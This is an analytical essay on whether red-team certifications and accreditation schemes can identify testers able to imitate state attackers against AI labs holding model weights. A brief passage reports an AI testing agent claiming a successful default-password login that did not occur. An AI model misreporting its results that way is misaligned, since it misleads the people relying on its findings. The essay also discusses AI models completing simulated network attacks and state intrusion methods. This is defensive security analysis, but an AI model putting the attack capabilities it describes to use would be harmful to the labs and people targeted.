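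The testers may still have been skilled, since real state attackers also take the easy route when there is one. In the same publication, the NCSC cites Volt Typhoon, a highly capable group that has targeted American infrastructure. The group used valid login details to keep its access and tools already on its victims' networks to avoid detection. A team that found an administrator's password on its second day and then spent a month looking for an unknown flaw would be imitating such a group poorly. Moving quietly with a stolen password can also take a lot of skill, though less when the monitoring is badly tuned.

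The results are also limited because they show only what the testers managed to find. If a bank has an exposed password and a subtle flaw in its payments software, an excellent team might notice both but need only the password, while an average team might never notice the flaw. Their reports could look much the same. The Bank's findings are good evidence that financial institutions still have basic weaknesses, but they don't show whether the testers could have succeeded without those weaknesses.

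The Bank doesn't treat accredited teams as interchangeable. It strongly encourages institutions to change provider between tests, because different companies use different methods, and says regulators will look more closely at institutions that don't. The European Central Bank gives similar advice. There would be much less reason to pay a new company to learn an institution's systems if accreditation ensured that every team would find everything important.

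A record of successful CBEST tests is therefore most useful for predicting what a team would do against a lab with weaknesses similar to those of banks. If such a team attacks an AI lab and fails, the lab has probably fixed many of the problems that banks still have. But if the lab had already fixed its passwords, separated its networks and trained its helpdesk, the testers would have needed skills that their work at banks may never have required. It is worth asking the company for an example of a client where the easy routes were closed, and what its testers did next.

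## How much a pass says about skill

Everyone who passes the CCRTS gets the same certificate, whether they barely passed or could have finished the practical in half the time. The certificate is therefore decent evidence of basic competence but almost no evidence of skill beyond that. It helps a buyer avoid incompetent testers, but it is much less useful to an AI lab that wants testers comparable to a foreign intelligence service.

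### Near the cut score and far above it

Test designers use the term *test information* for how precisely a result measures ability. In the simplest standard model of a pass/fail examination, it is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the candidate's chance of passing. This product is 0.25 for a candidate with an even chance, 0.09 for one with a 90% chance, and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. The examination therefore provides about 25 times as much information about the ability of a candidate near the cut score as about that of one with a 99% chance. A pass does little to distinguish the latter from a much better tester, because both will almost certainly pass.

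A buyer who sees the marks can tell Reid, who barely passed the assault course with 120, from someone who scored 175. But two candidates who complete every task get the same score, even if one could have done much more. To separate them, the examiner would need tasks that most competent testers fail.

CREST has good reasons not to set such tasks. In a webinar about its redesigned examinations, CREST (2024) said one aim was that a "skilled & prepared person can pass first time". It also wanted the examinations to be cheap to run, to be available worldwide and to remain a "badge of honour". These aims suit a qualification that people need in order to work. But the skilled and prepared person is presumably a competent commercial tester, and an examination designed to let that person through can't also pick out somebody far better.

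Economists call a credential a *signal* when able people can get it more easily than others, so that an employer can infer an ability it can't observe. A weak tester might fail the CCRTS several times before giving up. A competent one might need some weeks of study and £1,600 in fees, and a brilliant one would pay the same fees and perhaps study less. The certificate can therefore separate weak testers from competent ones, but it does little to separate competent testers from brilliant ones. Once most competent testers hold it, holding it is unremarkable, though a buyer may reasonably wonder about a tester who doesn't.

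### A thousand teams

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a lab can choose from 1,000 teams, of which 2% are state-grade, 60% are competent and 38% are weak. Each team's lead tester sits the same examination. The pass rate is 99% for lead testers from state-grade teams, 90% for those from competent teams and 20% for those from weak teams.

| Kind of team | Number | Chance of passing | Number that pass | Share of those that pass |
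|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-grade | 20 | 99% | 19.8 | 3% |
| Competent | 600 | 90% | 540 | 85% |
| Weak | 380 | 20% | 76 | 12% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 635.8 | 100% |

If the lab picks a team at random, it has a 38% chance of getting a weak one. If it picks at random from the teams that passed, that chance falls to about 12%, but its chance of getting a state-grade team rises only from 2% to about 3%.

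This is because a competent team is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a weak one (90 ÷ 20), while a state-grade team is only 1.1 times as likely to pass as a competent one (99 ÷ 90). There are 30 competent teams for every state-grade team before the examination, and 27 among those that pass. Nearly all of the rise from 2% to 3% comes from weak teams dropping out. Even an examination that failed every weak team and passed all the others would raise the state-grade share only to 3.2%.

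Collecting more certificates doesn't help much. If the teams sat ten examinations with these pass rates, and the results were independent, about 8% of the teams that passed all ten would be state-grade. In practice the figure would be lower, because similar examinations mostly test the same abilities.

A pass in a much harder examination would be stronger evidence that a team was state-grade. Suppose 60% of the 20 state-grade teams passed, along with 2% of competent teams and no weak ones. Twelve state-grade teams and twelve competent teams would pass, so a team that passed would have an even chance of being state-grade. But 976 of the 1,000 teams would fail, including eight of the state-grade teams, so an industry body seems unlikely to sell such an examination to its members.

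The numbers also depend on the share of weak teams among those the lab is considering. If it considers only well-known companies, and just 5% of their teams are weak, asking for a pass lowers that share to about 1%, so the lab gains less by asking. The 2% is probably too high as well, since quite possibly no commercial team has a state's resources and access.

### What researchers have measured

Test designers call an examination *valid* for a purpose if its results predict what they are supposed to predict. To check this for the CCRTS, a researcher could give certified and uncertified testers the same network and compare what they achieve. Nobody seems to have published such a study of any CREST certificate. Knowles and colleagues noted in 2016 that there was not yet even an empirical review of how effective penetration testing itself is in practice.

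For *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, Knowles, Such and colleagues reviewed 74 security qualifications and surveyed 153 people, about two-thirds of them practitioners. Sixty of the qualifications used multiple-choice tests, and about half used nothing else. Respondents rated multiple choice the least effective of five assessment methods. Only 15% called it very good or excellent, compared with about 46% for practical examinations in a virtual lab. Oral examinations were rated nearly as highly as practical ones, but only four of the 74 qualifications required one.

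The red-team certificate does quite well on this measure. At the time, the CCSAS used all five methods except the oral examination, though CREST has since dropped its check of earlier qualifications. But the survey recorded opinions, because its designers had no performance data. Testers who have taken a practical examination may overrate it because it was hard.

### Ten professionals on one network

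The closest thing to a direct test of certificates comes from a study with a different purpose. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each tester had an ordinary student account, four days of access and up to ten hours of active work. The researchers checked every reported flaw and scored it for severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. They also published each tester's certificates, so readers can compare them with the scores.

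| Tester | Certificates listed | OSCP or CRTO | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8 | OSCP | 13 | 111.4 |
| P2 | 5 | CRTO | 8 | 90.0 |
| P4 | 7 | CRTO | 13 | 85.8 |
| P5 | 3 | OSCP | 7 | 68.4 |
| P3 | 1 | OSCP | 7 | 65.0 |
| P8 | 1 | CRTO | 4 | 53.0 |
| P9 | 2 | Neither | 5 | 48.0 |
| P10 | 1 | CRTO | 6 | 39.0 |
| P6 | 1 | OSCP | 3 | 26.4 |
| P7 | 2 | OSCP | 3 | 25.4 |

Five of the ten testers held OffSec's OSCP, and they included the best and the two worst of the ten. The highest score among these five was more than four times the lowest. They averaged 59, compared with 63 for the five without it, so knowing that one of these ten people had an OSCP would not have helped predict their score.

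The number of certificates a tester holds looks more useful. The three testers with five or more took the top three places, and nobody else had more than three. People who keep sitting examinations may be keen and keep learning, which would make the number of passes more informative than any single one. But this pattern comes from ten people and was noticed after the results were known, and the top scorer had also done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start. None of the ten listed a CREST certificate, so the study can't show how CREST's certificates compare.

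Lin and colleagues describe certificates as reliable indicators of competence, citing surveys in which employers value certified staff and the salaries that OSCP holders earn. This evidence shows that employers believe in certificates, but it doesn't show that certified people perform better. The spread among the study's own OSCP holders gives some reason for doubt.

The differences in which flaws the testers found may matter even more to a lab. Together they found 49 distinct flaws. Most testers found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. A client who had hired only one of the ten, even the best, would have missed at least 36. Some misses were oversights, as when one of the strongest testers noted a promising server early on and never went back to it. Others gave up on an old machine because their web browsers would not load its login page.

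Students show a similar spread. In *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course Around the OWASP Application Security Verification* (2021), student teams working separately recorded more than 450 vulnerabilities, some of them mistaken, which came down to 191 distinct ones. Comparing two teams' findings can therefore give a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities both missed.

Finds were also fairly concentrated in the university study, where three of the ten testers made about half of the valid reports. Raw payment figures from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for each flaw they report, might show the same pattern among thousands of people, but they would be hard to interpret. Someone who earns a lot may be unusually skilled, may work at it full time or may have picked an easy target.

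The university study was also limited in how much skill it could show. It rated how hard each flaw was to exploit from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for attacks that need a state's resources, and no tester reported a flaw above 8. The university's technical staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The results show large differences among commercial testers over a short period, but a tester with state-level skill might not have stood out much on a network where default passwords still worked.

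### The 2020 leak

All of this assumes that candidates pass because of their own skill. Documents that appeared online in August 2020 cast doubt on that assumption. They carried the branding of NCC Group, a Manchester-based security company and CREST member. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* describes a folder marked "cheatsheets", multiple-choice questions with answers, and step-by-step guidance on passing CREST's examinations. One file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time" and advised candidates to speak to their manager to book it.

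CREST first said that the documents were mostly a member company's training material, with a small amount of old examination content that it no longer used. NCC Group said some of the material was old and some had nothing to do with the company. CREST then appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, and the NCSC also became involved. CREST's British chair was a director at NCC Group, so he stood aside.

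CREST's investigation into the NCC Group exam leak took a year. According to Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, the investigator reviewed about 400 files, found 25 of concern and interviewed 22 people in confidence. The files related to the two CCT examinations, which CHECK Team Leaders can take. CREST concluded that people at NCC Group had twice broken CREST's code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements between 2012 and 2014. An employee had discussed the examinations improperly, and somebody had written notes based on them.

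CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer. It found that the case fell short of its threshold for expulsion and instead imposed new security and process requirements. NCC Group (2021) accepted these and stressed that the investigator had found no evidence that the company knew about or condoned the breaches, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) adds that nobody established who had posted the files.

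Some testers were unhappy with how CREST handled the case. The Pwnie Awards, a satirical security prize, nominated the investigation in *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail*, complaining that CREST had kept the investigator's report confidential. CREST published a final statement that August, with an accompanying report. But a panel of NCC Group's peers from CREST's elected executive had decided what to recommend, so outsiders understandably wanted to read the evidence themselves.

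The finding that no candidate benefited is only somewhat reassuring. CREST said it saw no "anomalies" suggesting that NCC Group's candidates had exploited the material. Such a check would probably catch a group of candidates who all gave the same odd answer, but it might easily miss a few who knew roughly what to revise and did a little better as a result.

In the earlier example, suppose that leaked notes raise a weak team's chance of passing from 20% to 50% and don't affect the other teams. Then 190 weak teams pass instead of 76, and they make up about 25% of the teams that pass instead of 12%. The state-grade share hardly changes because it was already tiny. Leaks therefore make a pass/fail exam worse at screening out weak testers, which is the one thing it does well.

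CREST updated the examinations as a precaution, promised members clearer guidance on what their training may include, and said it would add declarations about training material to its accreditation process. It has since redesigned the examinations, which should also help, although it doesn't present the redesign as a response to the leak. CREST says it can now release new content with much less work, and leaked questions are less useful when the questions change often. Any certificates that depended on notes from 2012 to 2014 presumably expired long ago.

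### AI agents on practice networks

Since April 2026, AI models have been able to get through practice networks much larger than an examiner could fit into a three-hour exam. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built one called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the work involved as reconnaissance, exploiting flaws, stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

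AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

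Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the leading models. NIST, the American standards agency, found that one of them, Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the open-weight models it tested lag by four to seven months. It also estimates that a full attempt costs about $85 with some of Anthropic's earlier models and between $1 and $46 with two open-weight ones, though none of these models has completed the network.

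Models also do well against human competitors. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) reports that Tenzai's automated tester beat more than 99% of the people in a set of hacking competitions. In the university study, an AI agent built from 2025 models would have come second among the ten professionals.

AISI's tests were easier than CREST examinations in that their networks have no active defenders and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. The CCRTS, by contrast, has a separate score for staying hidden. A model that finished The Last Ones could probably pass the CCRTS assault course, but might still fail on tradecraft.

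AISI has the same problem as CREST with distinguishing between top performers. It says undefended networks will soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says the newest models have already saturated AISI's tests. AISI can make its tests harder because it doesn't need most models to pass, so its solution is to build networks with monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

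Candidates could cheat by consulting an AI model during the examination. This would be hard in CREST's practicals, which now take place in supervised test centres on computers that CREST supplies. It is probably easier in examinations like OffSec's, which candidates take at home while invigilators watch by webcam. But CREST candidates can bring their own files, which could include a tool written by a model to get past the antivirus software.

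A pass also predicts less about a tester's work if everyone can use a model on the job. A tester who would fail the CCRTS alone might now get through a weakly defended network with a model's help. This narrows the practical gap between weak and competent teams but doesn't close it, because somebody still has to check the model's findings. In the university study, 45% of one AI agent's submissions were invalid. An agent also reported logging in to a system with a default password when the system had only sent it back to the login page. A weak tester might include that mistake in the report, though a competent one would notice it immediately.

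A lab can therefore run such a model against its own systems before it hires anyone. If certified testers then find only what the model found, they have added little evidence about an attacker that can afford both the model and human testers.

### What certificates are good for

A lab can look up a certificate in a few minutes, whereas judging a team by watching it work takes weeks. In the example, requiring a pass cuts the chance of hiring a weak team from more than one in three to about one in eight, and excludes only one in a hundred of the state-grade teams. That makes the check well worth doing, and it also leaves the lab with fewer teams to examine closely.

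Screening out weak teams matters even to a lab that worries mainly about state attackers, because a weak team can crash a live system, or miss an easy way in and then write a reassuring report. The less successful testers in the university study tended to trust their automated tools without checking the results. Most of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed in 2016 were satisfied enough with the British examining bodies to oppose a new standard for individuals. They also thought such a standard would struggle to keep up with changing techniques.

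CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, makes the broader claim that its standards assure buyers of testing that is "technically robust, professionally delivered and able to withstand scrutiny", on a page by Claranet (2026), a long-standing CREST member. This is a fair description of a minimum, but "robust" would mislead a reader who took it to cover the kind of attacker that a lab fears most.

Certificates also give an outside body some power over testers' conduct. CREST could investigate NCC Group and impose requirements on it because the company had agreed to CREST's code, while a buyer who hires an unaffiliated tester may have only a contract to rely on. This oversight could be stronger, and Brian Honan, a security consultant quoted by Muncaster, thinks the industry still lacks accountability for testers, their employers and the certification bodies themselves.

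The case for certificates is weakest when a lab *requires* one, because the strongest testers may never have bothered to get it. Someone who has spent ten years attacking networks for an intelligence service gains little from a three-hour examination if their new employer knows their background. If only half of the 20 state-grade teams in the example sit the examination, while all the other teams do, state-grade teams make up 1.6% of those that pass, less than the 2% the lab started with. A lab looking for exceptional testers should ask an uncertified team for other evidence of its skill, and reject it only if that evidence is poor.

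## What a state attacker has that no examination measures

Suppose Okafor, the invented tester who narrowly failed the CCRTS, passes the retake and after ten more years is as good a hacker as anyone in a foreign intelligence service. Okafor still can't tap a phone line, draw on a store of secret software flaws or offer a lab's engineer a bribe. A much harder examination than the current ones could in principle measure everything Okafor has learned. It couldn't measure an intelligence service's resources and legal authority, because those belong to the employer rather than the individual hacker.

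An OC5 attacker, the kind behind a leading state's few top-priority operations, has advantages of both sorts over a certified commercial team.

| | Certified commercial team | OC5 attacker | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Often three to ten, mostly hackers | The equivalent of 1,000, from many professions | Skill per person; resources for the number |
| Time | Weeks or months | Years | Resources |
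| Money | The client's fee | Up to $1 billion | Resources |
| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | Few or none | Possibly dozens | Skill to find them; resources and authority to stockpile them |
| Infrastructure | Rented servers and commercial tools | Networks and access built up over decades | Resources and authority |
| Physical and human access | Break-ins and deception that the client has approved | Also bribery, extortion, planted staff and armed entry | Partly skill, mostly authority |
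| Intelligence about the target | Some weeks of research | Interception and long-standing sources | Skill to analyse it; authority to collect it |
| Legal permission | The client's consent, within the law | The protection of a state | Authority |

### Where the two attackers differ

Many of the people in a state operation aren't hackers, though those who are may well be better than commercial testers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* also lists social engineers, saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, and human intelligence agents. Examiners could test these professions, but each would need its own examination.

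A state attacker's advantage comes more from what the state already owns than from its billion-dollar budget. Spread over 1,000 people for two years, that budget is $500,000 per person-year. An OC3 attacker with ten people, six months and $1 million has $200,000 per person-year, so the state has only 2.5 times as much.

No examination measures a state attacker's stock of *zero-days*, flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed, though OffSec's hardest examination partly tests the skill needed to find one. RAND lists access to zero-days at scale as a separate method of attack, because defences that stop an attacker with two zero-days can fail against one with fifty, who can also break the monitoring software and the backup defences.

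RAND estimates that a single zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so fifty of the most expensive would cost $125 million. That is an eighth of the largest OC5 budget and far more than a lab is likely to pay for a test. A state can also build a stockpile without buying it. RAND cites a 2017 study in which the median time between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider detecting it was five years. A state that found ten a year and kept each for about five years would hold roughly fifty. Some states can also use the law. According to RAND, China requires anyone who finds a zero-day to tell the government before telling the product's maker. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, and AI tools that find flaws quickly could shorten the life of a stockpile or help a commercial team build one.

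*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) defines an attacker's infrastructure as the assets it already has, not those it could acquire with more resources. A commercial team may have some rented servers, but it can't keep them entirely secret. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers should give the bank's control group their domain names, infrastructure details and file fingerprints before the test, as far as possible, so that the group can tell the test from a real attack.

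A state's infrastructure can include companies its victims buy from. RAND cites Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned an encryption company, Crypto AG, and weakened its devices. Customers that relied on those devices were exposed before anyone had planned an operation against them in particular, an advantage that no candidate could bring to an examination.

Testers and state attackers can both use some physical and human methods. The same guidance says some national versions of TIBER let testers break into a building or plant a device. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) mentions sending people into an organisation under a cover story, if lawyers find that the law allows it, but says contracts should rule out blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. An examiner could test persuasion by hiring an actor to play an engineer. The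 state's advantage is that it can threaten or bribe a real engineer and protect the officer who does so.

Human intelligence, the use of people as sources, may be the most important difference. Experts at a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently ranked it as the top threat. They were discussing research know-how, which employees can carry in their heads, so the finding applies less strongly to weights, which run to terabytes. But an employee with access to the weights would still be valuable to a thief.

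A state also knows more about its target. The European Commission says that gathering intelligence for a threat-led test typically takes about four weeks. In that time an analyst might learn from job advertisements which software a lab uses. An equally skilled analyst at an intelligence service that has been reading the lab's messages for three years might know which administrator puts off installing updates and which one is in debt.

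Legal permission affects nearly everything else, including some ordinary attacks. A lab can consent to an attack on its own systems, but not on an employee's home computer or a supplier's network. RAND describes how the theft from LastPass, a password manager, began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer. The thieves who stole customer data from Target, an American retailer, first broke into a company that serviced its heating and air conditioning. Neither attack required a state's abilities, but a commercial team would have needed permission from the employee or the supplier to try it. The European Central Bank recommends that organisations write permission for testing into their suppliers' contracts, which helps where the suppliers agree.

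### 0.7 person-years against 2,000

European bank-testing rules normally require at least three testers, and the shortest test they permit lasts 12 weeks. Three testers can put in at most 36 person-weeks in that time, or about 0.7 person-years. RAND describes the OC5 attacker as having 1,000 people and "years". If that means two years, the attacker puts in 2,000 person-years, about 2,900 times as much.

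Two years is a cautious reading, but many commercial teams are larger than the legal minimum. Ten testers working for six months would put in five person-years, which would lower the ratio to 400. RAND also describes an operation "comparable to" 1,000 people, so a real one might have a smaller staff and better tools.

Suppose there is one route to the weights, and each week of work by anyone has the same small chance of finding it. How much more likely the state is to succeed then depends on how much work the route takes to find on average, so we can't conclude that the state is 2,900 times as likely to succeed.

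| Average work needed to find the route | Chance that the smallest team finds it | Chance that the OC5 attacker finds it | Ratio of the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 person-years | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 10 person-years | 7% | Almost 100% | 15 |
| 1,000 person-years | 0.07% | 86% | About 1,250 |
| 100,000 person-years | 0.0007% | 2% | About 2,900 |

If a lab keeps an administrator's password in a shared folder, both the small team and the state will get in, and the state's extra 1,999 person-years make no difference. If the lab's weakest point takes ten person-years to find, the small team will probably fail and write a reassuring report, while the state will almost certainly succeed. The ratio of their chances of success approaches the ratio of their effort only when both are likely to fail.

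The model is crude because weeks of work aren't interchangeable. A thousand people can't usefully examine one firewall, and many of them would be translating documents or arranging travel. But extra weeks wouldn't give three testers a wiretap. The state can also wait, perhaps for the lab to replace its servers or hire somebody careless. The ratio therefore roughly indicates how thoroughly each side can search, but not whether there is anything easy to find.

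### Could any examination certify a state-grade team?

There is an argument that no examination could ever do this, however well CREST or anyone else designed it:

1. An examination must be lawful.
2. It must be short.
3. It must be repeatable, so that candidates face comparable tasks.
4. Its examiners can build it only on public knowledge.
5. A state's capability is partly secret, slow and collective.
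6. A pass therefore can't establish that a team has that capability.

The law rules out fewer tests than it seems to. An examiner can build a practice network, hire actors to play its staff, and let candidates attack or deceive them in ways that would be crimes elsewhere. The test would be imperfect, since an actor who accepts a pretend bribe doesn't risk prison as a real engineer would. But most hacking skills work the same way on a practice network. The law mainly prevents an examiner from testing skills such as intercepting a stranger's calls or tampering with a supplier's products.

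Examinations need to be short because of cost. An examiner could set a six-month examination, and OffSec already runs one that lasts nearly 72 hours. But a team of six would spend three person-years on a six-month examination. If a person-year costs their employer $200,000, one attempt would cost $600,000 before any fee. The premise that examinations must be short therefore holds for those that companies would be willing to pay for, but not for every possible examination.

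Repeatability is a more serious constraint, because a flaw no longer tests discovery once candidates know about it. If an examiner put a real zero-day in the practice network, the first candidates to find it could use it, sell it or tell their colleagues. The NCC Group leak showed that examination content can spread even when candidates have signed non-disclosure agreements. An examiner could instead write new software with a new flaw for every sitting. That would test discovery well, but it would be hard to keep the flaws equally difficult from one sitting to the next.

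Private examiners can test only what is publicly known, and it is easy to underestimate how much that leaves out. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, became public in the late 1980s. RAND notes that IBM had discovered it by 1974, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence agency, already knew about it. A private examiner writing a code-breaking exam in 1980 couldn't have asked about the method and wouldn't have known that anything was missing.

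An examiner could get round this by marking results instead of methods, as CREST's software does. A candidate who used the secret method in 1980 would have earned full marks for breaking the cipher, but would also have revealed that someone could break it. Anyone who knew the secret therefore had a good reason not to use it in an examination.

The premise about states is harder to check because much of the evidence is secret. RAND's experts disagreed widely about what it would take to stop the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A panel that divided would struggle to agree on a pass mark. An examiner could test collective skill more easily, by examining six people together and watching how they divide the work. Slowness is harder to test, because even a six-month examination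 couldn't show whether a team would keep its access for three years.

The conclusion is correct, but the argument for it is stronger on resources than on skill. A longer examination with original flaws, human defenders and a team of candidates could identify much better hackers than the CCRTS does. It still couldn't show that they had a state's resources and access, which a state-grade team needs by definition.

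### States often use ordinary methods

One objection is that a lab may not need a state-grade team, because many state intrusions use techniques that any certified red teamer knows. RAND's examples include several attacks widely attributed to states. In 2015, attackers used targeted emails to obtain login details and took control of part of Ukraine's power grid. The 2014 Sony hack involved a password-guessing program. The attackers who stole American government personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management are thought to have tricked people into giving up their login details.

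The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rated several methods as feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's sophistication. If a lab has made such mistakes, a certified team can do more or less what a state attacker would do.

The objection holds for poorly defended labs, but the public record of attacks makes it look stronger than it is. The best-resourced attacks rarely become public, as RAND's national-security experts warned, and clumsy or ordinary ones may be easier to notice.

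States also have a reason to save their best tools, because each use of a zero-day risks revealing it. It makes sense to try a stolen password first. RAND's cases suggest that attackers put more resources into harder targets. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four zero-days. Operation Triangulation used four to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. A lab that has fixed its passwords and trained its staff should expect an attack more like the one on Kaspersky than the one on Sony.

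A certified team is therefore well suited to finding out whether the easier routes are open. Closing them helps even against an OC5 attacker, who then has to risk scarcer tools or recruit someone. But testing the easier routes doesn't show whether the harder ones would work.

### Giving testers the access a state would have won

A stronger objection to the impossibility argument is that if testers can't break in as a state would, the lab can let them in and see what happens next. In an *assumed breach*, the testers start with access they've been given, such as an employee's laptop and password. In a threat-led test, the client can give similar help, called a *leg-up*, partway through.

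The European Commission defines a leg-up as help from the control group that lets testers continue along a route when they can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. The financial authority must agree to it. According to the European Central Bank, testers might need one because they have run out of time, they don't know enough about the business, or the bank has successfully defended itself. Testers plan for possible leg-ups in advance, with a deadline for each and a named person responsible for granting it, so that the test doesn't stop while someone arranges the help.

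According to mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, testers prefer information they could have found with more time. Their second choice is help with a task the rules of the test prevent them from doing, and their last is access that a real attacker could have obtained. In each case, they should get the least help that lets them continue.

As a last resort, the European rules also permit "catch-and-release", in which the defenders detect the testers and then let them carry on. This makes sense in a TIBER test, which is meant to teach the bank something and has no pass or fail. But the client would mislead people if it then announced that the testers had needed 12 weeks to reach their goal, without mentioning the help. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the testers' report to list every leg-up and allowance.

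An AI lab could go much further. RAND's SL3 benchmark already calls for an elite outside team with expanded access, including to the lab's designs and code, and for tests of what an insider could do. Thiergart and colleagues recommend keeping the weights in an enclave with a physical limit on how fast data can leave, so that a thief who gets past every other defence still can't get them out. Testers can check that limit without a zero-day if the lab gives them full control of a machine inside the enclave and asks them to send out a dummy file.

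If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second, copying everything would take about 185 days, longer than most tests. But the limit allows only 450 megabytes an hour, so the testers can see within an hour whether they have sent out far more than that. If they have, the lab has found a serious flaw without spending a billion dollars or bribing anyone.

Commercial tests can be informative about OC5 attackers. If the lab gives a commercial team generous access, the team can provide good evidence about a particular inner defence. That access also makes the state's most expensive steps matter less, since the lab can assume that the state would succeed at them.

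### What such a test leaves unmeasured

If testers start with an engineer's laptop and reach the weights, the lab knows that anyone who gets such a laptop could do the same. It doesn't know how likely a state is to get one, or whether staff would notice the deceptive email, odd job applicant or break-in that came first. The lab can assume that a state would get one unnoticed, but its directors may then find it hard to decide whether to spend money on vetting staff or on the inner defences.

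The gift also replaces only one of the state's capabilities. Once inside, the testers go back to their own tools, while a state might have zero-days for the inner defences too. The lab can imitate such an exploit by switching a defence off, but a state may be able to beat several defences at once. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security. Removing each layer in turn takes eight tests, and removing every pair takes another 28. A real programme would have to choose a few combinations, and a state might be able to beat one that wasn't tested.

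A lab can't give testers a capability it hasn't thought of. It can give them a leg-up, such as a password or a compromised server, because it knows that attackers obtain such things. In 1980, a company testing its encryption wouldn't have thought to assume that an attacker had differential cryptanalysis. Leg-ups are therefore best at testing whether a lab would survive failures it has already imagined.

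Time is also hard to give to testers. In the bandwidth example, an hour is enough to measure how fast the data can leave, but the thief would have to keep copying for 185 days unnoticed. Staff might look into the unexplained traffic in the second month, or they might get used to it. A 12-week test would end before the lab learned whether the copying could go unnoticed for all 185 days.

No examination measures trust either. A tester with an engineer's account has only that engineer's permissions, while a recruited insider would also have five years of friendships and know which alarms everyone ignores.

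To address the remaining gap, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. They would use zero-days, physical intrusion and methods that "commercial penetration testing cannot replicate", and also run tests with insiders' login details. Such teams could bring secret tools and experience that no leg-up provides. But an exercise that fits into a quarter would be much shorter than an OC5 operation, and American agencies would presumably have to treat an American lab's employees more gently than a hostile service would.

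## How governments certify red teams

The NSA, one of the agencies Nevo would send against AI labs, already helps decide which of the US Defense Department's hackers may attack military networks. If any existing scheme can identify a state-grade team, this one probably can, because the teams it assesses work for a state and can draw on secret intelligence. But for years the Pentagon's test office has reported that these teams struggle to imitate the most capable attackers.

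### Two approvals for one team

The Department of Defense's instruction *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) sets the current rules and overrides an older military manual wherever the two conflict. Unlike CREST, the Pentagon uses both "certified" and "accredited" to describe a team. The NSA certifies the team, and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, accredits it.

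Before a US Defense Department red team can be certified, the head of its component, such as the Navy, must nominate it. The NSA then uses a handbook and a set of scoring metrics to evaluate how well the team can imitate adversaries and whether it can work across military networks with minimal risk. The NSA sends a recommendation to Cyber Command, which decides whether to let the team operate. The department's chief information officer rules on any challenge to a decision.

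The NSA's evaluation is better evidence than a CCRTS in one important respect, because the NSA evaluates the team that will do the work, whereas CREST examines candidates individually. But the department's instruction leaves out the scoring metrics, so outsiders can't tell from it how well a team has to imitate an attacker.

The instruction also sets no interval for re-evaluating a team. The NSA must review its standards every year or as needed. Teams must tell Cyber Command about significant changes in personnel, so a team that loses its best hackers should have to report it, though the department doesn't define "significant".

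Teams can include soldiers, civilians and contractors, so a commercial company may well employ people who once served on an NSA-certified team. That experience is relevant, but the certification belonged to the team, and the tester no longer has the team's intelligence, tools or legal authority. The Department of Defense's *8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025) also lists a job category for individuals, Red Team Specialist. A lab could ask a former military tester whether they held that role and what they did in it.

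### What an accredited team may do

Unless the chief information officer grants a waiver, every team must be able to fill three roles.

| Role | What the team attacks | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition tester | Systems the department is developing or buying | The system's owners may know and take part |
| Operational vulnerability assessor | Live networks | Only a few "trusted agents" know the details |
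| Aggressor | Networks in a military exercise | The staff who control the exercise |

The aggressor role comes closest to requiring the skill of a state attacker. The Department of Defense wants aggressors to emulate a particular adversary's capabilities and methods and, "if possible", to replicate them. The qualification is sensible because nobody can fully replicate a foreign service whose best methods are unknown.

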